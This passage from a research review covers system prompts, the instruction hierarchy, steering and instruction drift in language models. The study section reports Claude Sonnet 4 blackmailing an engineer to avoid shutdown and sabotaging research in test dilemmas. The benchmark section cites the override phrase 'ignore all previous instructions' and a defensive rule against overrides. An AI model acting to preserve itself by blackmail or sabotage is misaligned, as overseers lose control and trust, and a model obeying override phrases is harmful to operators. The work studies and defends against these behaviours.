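Distilled models show this spillover. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the medical prompt, its accuracy on harmful text fell substantially, and the consistency term prevented much of the loss. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on the prompt for harmful text and tested it on medical questions. Their method kept the model's medical accuracy about the same, roughly 4 points higher than the older method did. A system prompt can also affect requests it wasn't written for, as the refusals of harmless questions showed, but only in conversations that contain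 it.

A system prompt's share of the attention tends to fall as the context grows. Fine-tuning changes the weights instead of adding tokens to the context, so a longer context doesn't dilute its effect in this way. Trained behaviour may still weaken in a long conversation if the text produces internal states unlike any that occurred in training.

### How trained behaviour generalises

Mishra and colleagues say that learning from a prompt can generalise better than fine-tuning when examples are scarce. Their results with four examples are more mixed. In seven tests, they gave Qwen3-4B-Base examples from one dataset and tested it on a related one. Prompting was more accurate in four tests and fine-tuning in the other three. With film reviews as examples, the prompted model was better at classifying the sentiment of poems (65.1% against 56.5%), but the fine-tuned model was much better on financial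 news (68.4% against 41.9%). The prompted model was better calibrated in all six tests where they measured calibration.

The best evidence for larger models and broader behaviour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%.

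A form of context distillation worked much better. The researchers added instructions to a model's system prompt while it generated the training responses, then deleted the instructions before training. The instructions told the model, for example, to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. The best instructions brought the rate down to about 3%. The assistant declined the unethical option in both sets of data, but it reasoned more about its values in the set generated with the added instructions.

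With about 85 million tokens of such data, the rate fell to about 1%, but training this close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues got the same rate from only 3 million tokens of different data, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. That model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since the rate was 19% when they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

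These experiments compare kinds of training with one another, not with a prompt that stays in place, but they show that good behaviour on cases like the training data is a poor guide to behaviour on other cases. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes more generally that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from inside one company, though the team making it investigates such failures.

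Earlier training also affects what a model learns from a given set of examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values each model was meant to have, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents.

Behaviour learned in training can still depend on a detail of the prompt. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the new name partly detached the model from the character its safety training had shaped, so it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AIs in stories.

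## When the system prompt and the user disagree

Training also determines which instruction a model follows when the system prompt and the user contradict each other. Suppose the system prompt says "Answer only in English" and the user asks for a reply in French. Under a rule called the instruction hierarchy, instructions from a source with more authority override conflicting ones from a source with less, so the model should follow the system prompt and reply in English. Wallace and others formalised the rule in 2024 and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conflicts to make the model follow it.

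OpenAI's current chain of command is part of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and when instructions conflict, the model should respect the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 but kept this chain of command. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the developers' limits.

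Nothing in the architecture enforces this ranking, so the model has to learn from training what the role tags mean.

### How often models keep the rule

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 direct conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. Among the 12 models in the main results, the rate ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average was 96.6%, so most of the failures came from the conflict.

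Compliance depended on the type of rule and its wording. Models respected limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. On a matched set of conflicts, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The language of the instructions also has a small effect. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-priority instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, with an average gain of 3 points.

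Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a much wider range in eight open models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program can check, such as English against Spanish or JSON against plain English. Every model followed the instructions more than 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time.

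To measure what the system prompt's position contributes, they also put both instructions into the user's message:

effect of position = (compliance with the instruction in the system prompt) − (compliance with it when both are in the user's message)

| Model | Effect of position, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss 20B | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
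| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

Moving an instruction into the system prompt therefore made the last three models less likely to follow it. A plausible reason for Gemma 3's near-zero result is that its chat template has no system role and puts the system prompt's text into the user's turn.

The models also differed in their response to forceful wording. Stating in the system prompt that it had absolute priority raised gpt-oss's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's message began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, the two Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of cases, while Gemma 4 31B's compliance stayed high.

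### Predicting which instruction will win

Llama 3.1 8B was the most extreme case, following the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. To test whether its activations still contained a signal about the conflict, Balp-Straffon and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and trained probes to predict which instruction the reply would follow. The best probe, at layer 26 of 32, had a balanced accuracy of 97%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, so a probe that always predicted "user" would score 50%, not 90%.

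Even 50% is too low a baseline, because some conflicts have a predictable winner. A classifier reached 80% using only which instructions were in conflict, who gave each one and how each was phrased, so the activations added 17 points. The best probes for Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss scored 95% and 93%, or 20 and 16 points above their own baselines. But those two probes used tokens from the reply, when the model had already begun to follow one of the instructions.

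The probe's training labels recorded which instruction the reply followed, not which had more authority. The probe therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Llama represents the system prompt as having priority but fails to follow it. A model that is about to write in French must contain something that makes a French word likely, and a probe can detect this even if the model doesn't represent the system prompt's authority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say they expected high accuracy for this reason.

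A probe trained to identify which of the two instructions came from the system prompt would be better evidence of knowledge if it worked on new kinds of conflict, including those in which the reply follows the user. The existing probes transferred poorly between categories of conflict. Their average accuracy was 68% in Qwen and 65% in gpt-oss when the researchers trained and tested them on the same category, but 50% and 56% when they tested them on other categories. Much of what the probes detected was evidently specific to certain instructions.

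### Steering Llama towards the system prompt

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a separate probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions, and added the result to the residual stream during the reply.

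Compliance with the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. These figures exclude broken replies, which can make compliance rates misleading. At another setting, compliance appeared to reach 27.6%, but 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops. No single probe direction came close to 53.0%. At a strength where the average direction gave 39.5% compliance, each of the four directions alone gave between 11% and 26%.

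The kind of probe that had predicted the outcome with 97% accuracy was nearly useless for steering. Its direction at layer 12 raised compliance to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The way this probe finds its direction explains how that can happen. It takes the difference between the average states for the two outcomes and divides out the normal variation:

direction = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

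Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and Σ describes how much the states vary within each outcome. Suppose the averages differ by 10 in one coordinate and by 1 in another, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probe's direction is then (0.1, 100), which relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the difference is small but very consistent. Its cosine with the difference between the averages, (10, 1), is only 0.10. The best direction for telling two groups apart may therefore be far from the direction in which the states mostly differ, and later layers may not respond to it.

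The average of 53% also combines very different results. The researchers tested each conflict in two versions, swapping which instruction came from the system prompt. For lists and greetings, steering raised compliance above 65% in both versions. For JSON, it raised compliance to 85% when the system prompt specified plain text, but left it near zero when the system prompt specified JSON. In that conflict, the vector seems to have pushed the model towards plain text, whether that instruction came from the system prompt or the user. The tense conflict was similarly one-sided, and its checker sometimes counted the future tense as the present because it looked only for past-tense verbs.

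### An earlier test with a different result

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had already studied the same Llama model on 120,000 prompts. Some prompts split the conflicting instructions between the system prompt and the user's message. Others put both in the user's message and gave one more social weight, for instance by attributing them to a CEO and an intern, or to a majority and a minority. Probes could predict the outcome from early layers, and most of the improvement in their accuracy came by about layer 10. The directions they used for conflicts between system and user were almost unrelated to those for social conflicts.

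Zeng also calculated how much each instruction's tokens contributed directly, through the attention heads, to the score of the reply's first token. In conflicts between system and user, the system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. The system and user instructions pushed the score in opposite directions in 25.6% of their conflicts (the abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17%), which Zeng interprets as the model detecting the conflict. But the same result would occur without any separate detection if an instruction to reply in English lowered the score of "Je" and an instruction to reply in French raised it.

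To make a steering vector, Zeng subtracted the model's average activation in conflicts between system and user from its average in conflicts between majority and minority. Zeng hoped the model's strong obedience to majorities would carry over to system prompts. According to the abstract, the vector instead strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, and random vectors also increased compliance.

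The published examples suggest that the steering vector's effect is even less specific, pushing towards short answers and repetition whether the instruction for them is in the system prompt or comes from the user. In one example, the system prompt required fewer than 5 words about China's capital and the user asked for at least 30. The model initially obeyed the user, but stronger steering shortened the answer, moving it away from the favoured instruction. Steering also shortened the answer when the two instructions were swapped. In another example, one instruction required the word "like" at least ten times and the other required it fewer than twice. Under strong steering, the model used the word 20 times when the system prompt required many uses and 339 times, in a meaningless loop, when it required few. These effects may partly reflect damage to the model's ability to write.

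The result for English and French was also unclear. When the system prompt required English and the user asked for French, the unsteered model produced an apology in French and an offer to write the post in English. With steering, the response still began in French, but the post itself was in English.

### Separating authority from other effects

Both studies steered the same model at layer 12, but they built their vectors from different comparisons, so their results needn't conflict. It is still unclear whether either vector represents the system prompt's authority. The most informative control is to swap the instructions between the system prompt and the user message, provided that researchers report the two versions separately. The table uses invented figures for a conflict between JSON and plain text.

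| What the vector strengthens | Compliance when the system prompt asks for JSON | Compliance when the system prompt asks for plain text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no steering) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The system prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plain text | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| The instruction the model already favours | 0% | 0% | 0% |

We can't tell from the average whether a vector is for the system prompt or for plain text. The average does rule out the last row for Balp-Straffon and colleagues' vector, because the model had favoured the user and steering reversed many of its choices. Their results for lists and greetings fit the second row, and their JSON results look more like the third.

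A comparison with random vectors of the same length is also necessary, because any large disturbance might weaken the model's preference for the user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared several probe directions, some of which had little effect, but reported no results for random vectors. A fair test would use many random vectors at the same layer and discard broken replies in the same way.

They also built their vector from the same four conflicts they tested it on. Building it from three and testing it on the fourth, or on the other 37 in their collection, would show whether its effect generalises. Another check would be to put both instructions in the user's message. A vector for the system prompt's authority should then favour neither instruction, while one for following instructions in general might still change the result.

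### Changing the balance between two stored instructions

Zeng's later paper with Lee and colleagues, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), edits the stored values of the two instructions' own tokens, so it doesn't need a general direction. The method first finds the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the first token's score than the system prompt's does. In those heads, it multiplies the values of the system instruction's tokens by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. For example, if the system instruction contributed 1 unit and the user's contributed 4, they would now contribute 3.5 and 1. Unlike a boost to attention, this leaves the contributions of all other tokens in the head unchanged.

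Compliance with the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 14.2% to 83.2% in Llama 3.1 70B. When "You must always follow this constraint" was added to the system prompt instead, compliance never exceeded 32% in these models, and the set of heads that favoured the user hardly changed.

This study has the controls that the vector experiments lack. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing a random half of the heads gave between 59% and 69%, depending on the prompts, and editing only the heads that the method had not selected gave between 5% and 16%. Zeng and colleagues also reversed the direction of the edit, using prompts in which a CEO and an intern disagreed. When they strengthened the intern's instruction and weakened the CEO's, obedience to the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The edit can therefore favour either side, and doesn't just make the model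 follow instructions more.

These results help explain why the smaller models disobey. The system instruction was still in the cache in usable form, and the models usually followed it once its contribution was large enough. That doesn't mean the models represented the instruction's authority, because the researchers supplied that information by marking which tokens to strengthen.

The edit also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6% when it scaled the whole system prompt and the whole user message instead of only the conflicting instructions. The user's message contained the questions, so weakening it made them harder to answer. Reducing the user's values by only a quarter lowered the score to 64.2% and still raised compliance to 60.6%.

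### When the system prompt conflicts with a trained habit

Habits from post-training can also override a system prompt, even when the user asks for nothing that conflicts with it. A model told to play a six-year-old may still give the melting point of iron as 1,538 °C, because its training rewarded correct and helpful answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen the system prompt's effect by changing the model's scores for possible next tokens, without editing anything inside the model.

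At each step, they run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the target system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". If z_target and z_default are the two sets of scores, the new scores are

z = z_target + α(z_target − z_default).

With α = 0, the method is ordinary prompting. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reply could start with "1,538" or "Um", each treated as a single token. Under the child prompt, their scores are 2 and 1, so "1,538" has a probability of 73%. Under the default prompt, their scores are 4 and 0, so the child prompt lowers the first score by 2 and raises the second by 1. With α = 1, the method applies these changes again, which gives scores of 0 and 2 and raises the probability of "Um" to 88%.

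Since the model's final matrix is linear, this is equivalent to steering the last state, after its final rescaling, by α times the difference between the two runs' rescaled last states. The steering vector changes with each token, like the effect of a written prompt that Heyman and Vandeputte measured. The second run roughly doubles the computation.

The table gives some of the results as percentages.

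| Model and measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: checkable instructions followed (IFEval) | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: questions within its assigned field accepted | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: off-topic questions refused | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: disguised off-topic questions refused | 1.4 | 15.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B: maths problems solved as a weak student | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
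| Qwen2.5 14B: maths problems solved as a strong student | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |

At α = 1, Qwen's accuracy fell by about 60 points when it played a weak student but by only 2.5 when it played a strong one, so the method had strengthened the persona without much general damage. At α = 2, the strong student also got noticeably worse, so part of the weak student's further decline may be general damage too.

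On IFEval, where the instructions mostly agree with the model's habits, the gains were smaller. At α = 1, they ranged from about 1 to 8.5 points across five models. The average gain calculated from the published scores is 3.1 points, but the paper's text reports 5.2. Most models did worse at α = 2 than with no amplification.

In the tests with an assigned field, the system prompt conflicts with both the user's request and the model's trained tendency to help. Acceptance of permitted questions fell in all five models, according to Dong and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as stable. Amplifying a restriction, like raising attention to a list of forbidden topics, made the models apply it too widely.

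Replacing the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour largely avoided this. The new prompt was an instruction to be overly helpful and answer everything, whatever the model's role. With α = 3, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 96.2% of the questions in its field and refused 62.8% of the off-topic ones. It refused only 4.8% of the disguised ones, fewer than with the default prompt at α = 1.

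## How a prompt's influence fades over a long conversation

A model can stop following its system prompt just because the conversation has grown long, even when no message contradicts the prompt. Researchers call this instruction drift. The usual explanation is that the prompt's share of attention shrinks as text accumulates. Drift also depends on what the conversation is about, and in experiments that kept the length fixed and changed the content, content often mattered more than length.

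### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this fading in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and might be told to be joyful, while the copy being tested might be told to reply in French. Afterwards, at each round of the transcript, the researchers replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the tested copy answer it with the preceding conversation in its context. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French.

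The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, Llama 2 70B Chat followed its own prompt less and less, with a substantial loss within the eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept to its prompt better but still lost about 10%. Both models are several generations old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which compliance fell with conversation length across several model architectures.

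### Attention decay

Li and colleagues then measured w, the share of attention that goes to the system prompt, while the tested chatbot wrote its replies. They call its decline "attention decay". If a head attended equally to every token, the prompt's share would fall a little with each new token, whoever wrote it. For a 50-token prompt, the share would fall from 0.1 after 450 further tokens to 0.01 after 4,950.

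In the one head that Li and colleagues plotted, from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, however, w stayed almost constant within each reply and dropped sharply after each new user message. They explain this pattern with a simplified transformer that has no MLPs or normalisation. If the vectors of the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone, and the heads' matrices map that cone into itself, then everything the model writes stays close to the cone. A user's tokens can point in other directions, which widens the cone and makes the prompt's directions a smaller part of it.

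The explanation compares the sizes of cones without tracking how tokens are distributed inside them, so it doesn't predict attention weights. The data come from one attention head out of about a thousand, and they show only that attention and compliance fall together. Post-training seems to help somewhat. The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model gave its system prompt more attention than the base version did, although the share still declined.

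### Split-softmax

If lost attention causes the drift, restoring it should help. For this purpose, Li and colleagues devised split-softmax, which replaces w with

w′ = wᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1,

and scales down all other attention weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.1 rises to 0.32 and a share of 0.01 rises to 0.1. The method therefore multiplies the prompt's weights by about 3 in the first case and by 10 in the second, so the correction grows as attention declines. A boost by a constant factor doesn't do this.

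They compared split-softmax with two alternatives in Llama 2 70B Chat. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the system prompt, much as Dong and colleagues later did with a default prompt. All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered it by similar amounts. Guidance worked very well in the first round, but its effect then faded. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later on, though repetition also used up a lot of the context window.

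This comparison covered only five system prompts, in 20 pairings. It also can't confirm that attention decay causes drift, because raising attention to an instruction improves compliance even in a single short exchange, where attention has had no time to decay.

### Two prompts followed by the same text

In a real conversation, the content changes while the length grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, removed this difficulty by putting the same text after two different prompts. The title refers to the result in physics that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it. One prompt might begin "It was raining in Paris today" and the other "It was snowing in Paris today", with an identical passage from Wikipedia after both. If h(t) and h′(t) are the residual-stream states at the t-th token of that passage, the prompt offset is the length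 of their difference:

δ(t) = ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖

The passages are identical, so any difference must come from the prompts. An offset of zero would mean that the state at that token no longer depends on which prompt preceded the passage.

The offset shrank approximately as a power law,

δ(t) ∝ t^(−α),

where the exponent α measures how fast the model forgets. Ten times as much text multiplies the offset by 10^(−α). At α = 0.6 this factor is 0.25, so ten times the text leaves a quarter of the offset and a hundred times leaves a sixteenth. At α = 0.35, ten times the text leaves 45%.

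Xiang used four kinds of prompt pairs, with 100 pairs of each kind: sentences that differ in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Each pair came with eight passages, and the measurements ran to 1,024 tokens in the Pythia models and 2,048 in Qwen2.5. The table gives α in the last layer measured, averaged over the four kinds of pairs. The untrained models have the same architecture but random weights.

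| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, α was generally between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models and between 0.2 and 0.5 in untrained ones. Training therefore makes the prompt's influence fade faster, which is surprising if one expects training to make that influence last longer.

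A larger difference between prompts didn't last longer. In the trained Pythia 160M, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word. The unrelated pair started with a larger offset, but both offsets shrank by nearly the same proportion. The offset between paraphrases shrank somewhat more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

These exponents slightly overstate how much the prompt's influence fades, because they describe only the part of the offset that is the same for all eight passages. In trained models, the offset's direction depends partly on the passage. When Xiang included the part that varies, α in the upper half of Pythia 160M fell from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57.

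### Dilution and relay

Xiang's explanation begins with a limit on attention. Suppose every attention score lies between −B and B. Among n tokens, the largest weight that any one of them can receive is then

exp(B) / (n · exp(−B)) = exp(2B) / n.

If attention scores lie between −B and B, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others can receive at most P · exp(2B) / (P + t) of the total attention. Whatever the model has learned to attend to, this limit eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, an effect Xiang calls dilution.

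The prompt can also reach a token indirectly, through the tokens in between, a route that Xiang calls relay. Equal attention again gives a simple example. With a 50-token prompt, the j-th token after it takes a share of 50/(50 + j) from the prompt in the first layer. In the second layer, a token that averages over everything before it picks up, by relay,

1/(P + t) × Σⱼ P/(P + j) ≈ P/(P + t) × ln((P + t)/P).

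This is 0.23 at t = 450 and 0.046 at t = 4,950. Over the same stretch the direct share falls tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, but the relayed amount falls only fivefold. Each further layer can relay the information again and add another logarithm. For a model with L layers, Xiang proves that

δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t,

where C depends on the model's weights but not on P or t. Logarithms grow so slowly that the division by t wins in the end, and the offset must approach zero.

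The proof requires ordinary softmax attention over the whole context, and a model that normalises the input to each layer, as most current ones do. This normalisation keeps the attention scores bounded. The states must also not come too close to zero before normalisation, since dividing by a tiny length would magnify small differences. Xiang checked this on texts of up to 1,024 tokens but didn't prove it in general. The result doesn't cover layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, or models that scale up their attention scores as the context grows.

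To see which route matters in practice, Xiang split the attention heads' contributions to the offset in Pythia 160M into what they read directly from the prompt and what they read from later tokens (relay). Before training, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the late offset in every measured layer above the first. It hardly faded, which is why the prompt's influence fades so slowly in untrained models. Relay began to fade during roughly the first billion tokens of training. Attention sinks appeared only later, so they can't have started the change.

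The fully trained model is harder to interpret. In its last measured layer, the direct part faded with an exponent of 0.41 and the relayed part with an exponent of 0.23, but their sum faded faster than either, with an exponent of 0.63. This can happen because the two parts point in partly opposite directions late in the text. If the direct part goes from 10 to 5 and the relayed part from −4 to −3.5, their sum goes from 6 to 1.5. Forgetting in a trained model therefore depends on how the two parts cancel as well as on how much the prompt's share shrinks.

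### How far the result reaches

The bound is too loose to be useful for texts of the length that Xiang measured. It becomes informative only when the text length t is much larger than P · exp(Δ), where P is the prompt length and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that a token gives. In the lower layers of the trained Pythia 160M, Δ is typically 17 or 18, so exp(Δ) is more than 10 million. For a prompt of 26 tokens, about the average in these tests, the text would have to be much longer than 260 million tokens. The measured exponents, between 0.55 and 0.7, neither follow from the theorem nor contradict it. Xiang has a model that reproduces the untrained Pythia curves well, but none for trained networks.

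The measurements are limited to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and to prompts of a single sentence instead of pages of rules. All the exponents come from base models, so post-training on dialogue might change them.

The models were also reading human-written text, whereas a chatbot's context contains many of its own replies. In a preliminary run, though, text the model had generated gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human text. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) had a larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B, write 100-token poems, then recalculated each token's probability under other prompts, including one that presented the poem as something to rate. Xiang cites it as showing that the prompt's influence on these probabilities fades as the text grows.

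Even with the prompt and length fixed, how fast the prompt's influence faded depended on the kind of text that followed. Xiang repeated the measurements with Wikipedia sentences in random order. In the untrained Pythia 160M, the influence faded at the same rate as before, as pure dilution predicts. In the last layer of the trained Pythia 1B, however, the exponent for one-word changes fell from 0.60 to 0.48, so ten times the text would leave 33% of the offset instead of 25%. Xiang suggests that a coherent passage gives the upper layers something more relevant to attend to than the prompt, but didn't test this.

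### Compensating for dilution

Xiang next tried to cancel the dilution by adding

s · ln(n / P)

to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, where n is the number of tokens so far and s sets the strength. At s = 1, this multiplies their exponentials by n/P, so the boost grows with the context. In the equal-attention example, it raises the prompt's share from 0.1 to 0.53 in a context of 500 tokens and from 0.01 to 0.50 in one of 5,000. Xiang left out the prompt's first token, which is often an attention sink.

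The control applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the text that followed. The table gives α in the last measured layer of the trained Pythia 160M and the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
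| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the forgetting far more than the placebo did, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The placebo had some effect, probably because the tokens it boosted come right after the prompt and relay its information. When Xiang tuned the boost separately for each head, the fading stopped in the last measured layer, but perplexity rose by at least 140%.

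Xiang concludes that the forgetting cannot happen without dilution. For trained models, the experiment supports only the weaker claim that enough extra attention to the prompt can prevent the forgetting. The same boost would also counteract the loss if a model attended less to its prompt because recent text was more relevant, rather than because the context was longer.

With a system prompt to answer only in French, the small chat model Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct wrote 2,048 tokens entirely in French 31% of the time without the boost and 94% of the time at s = 0.5. The boost also made this model and its 1.5-billion-parameter version echo the instruction. The larger model talked about the instruction in the second half of 19% of its outputs without the boost and 56% to 69% with it. Some of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

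In a more natural test, the user wrote in English and asked the larger model for the next chapter of a story in each of eight turns. Without a boost, the model replied in French throughout 25 of 32 conversations. This rose to 29 with a boost that grew with the context, and to 28 with a constant boost of the same average strength. Late replies echoed the instruction no more than usual. With so few conversations, all these differences could be due to chance. Still, if dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should increasingly outperform the constant one as the conversation gets longer, and Xiang found no clear sign of that in eight turns.

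### When the text carries the prompt onward

In normal use, the prompt influences what the model writes, and those words then become part of the model's input. To find out what influence persists this way, Xiang had the models write freely 32 times for each prompt and trained a classifier to tell which of two prompts had produced a text. The classifier used only word counts from a short stretch of text, not the model's internal state.

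After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer identify a changed word, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 84% for Pythia 160M, where guessing would give 50%. But when the same text followed both prompts, the offset between an English and a French prompt faded about as fast as the other offsets. The language evidently persists through the generated text, because a French prompt makes the first words French and those words make more French likely. This effect doesn't always last. Between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen texts for each scene switched language partway through.

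The theorem is compatible with this result because it compares two prompts only when the text after them is identical. It also doesn't rule out a lasting direct influence. If the difference at token t shrinks like 1/t, the sum of the differences still grows without limit, so the prompt's small effects on each token could matter over a long conversation.

This suggests that some system prompt rules last longer than others. A rule about language or format shapes every reply, and each reply then serves as an example for the next. A ban on a rarely mentioned topic isn't visible in earlier replies, so the model may depend on the original instruction when the topic comes up. The experiments tested only short prompts, so this remains a guess. The same process can also work against a system prompt, as when Llama 2 picked up the other chatbot's instruction from its messages.

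### Drift that depends on the topic

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe a kind of drift that dilution doesn't explain well. They studied how far a model departs from its default character, the helpful assistant that post-training produces. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the residual-stream states over the replies. The Assistant Axis is a difference between averages:

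v = (average state as the default assistant) − (average state over the roles)

The product h·v measures how close a state h is to the default character. Steering the models away from the assistant end of the direction v made them more willing to take on other identities, and steering them towards it made them less likely to comply with harmful requests made through role-play.

The researchers then had three frontier models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. There were 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their default character in the coding and writing conversations but moved far from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three tested models showed this pattern with all three simulated users. The number of turns alone can't account for the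 drift, because it depended on the kind of conversation.

Lu and colleagues used a numerical summary of the meaning of the user's latest message to predict where the model's next reply would fall along the axis. The summary explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experiences and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away from that end.

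Drift could also reverse. In one conversation, the opening message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The model's position moved away from the assistant end when the user asked about the broker's background and back when the user asked for practical explanations. After enough practical questions, the model refused a request for help with a false passport in half of the runs. The return to normal might partly reflect dilution, since the instruction to play the broker was the oldest text in the context. But dilution only increases as a conversation gets longer, so it doesn't explain why the position moved back and forth with the questions.

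The conversations in the four areas had no system prompt, so there was no written instruction to dilute, and Lu and colleagues measured drift away from a character stored in the weights. Their results show that a conversation's content can change a model's persona, but not that content is what makes a model abandon a persona or rule given in a system prompt. The simulated user's messages also depended on the earlier conversation, so the apparent effect of the latest message may partly reflect what came before it.

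### Keeping activations within a normal range

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. If v has length 1 and τ is the lowest position they allow, the method changes each state as follows:

h → h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 10. If a state has h·v = 7, the method adds 3v to bring it to 10. A state at 12 stays as it is, whereas ordinary steering would shift both states. In the experiments, τ was the 25th percentile of positions along v in the role-play data, which is close to the default assistant's average. The cap applied at every token in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

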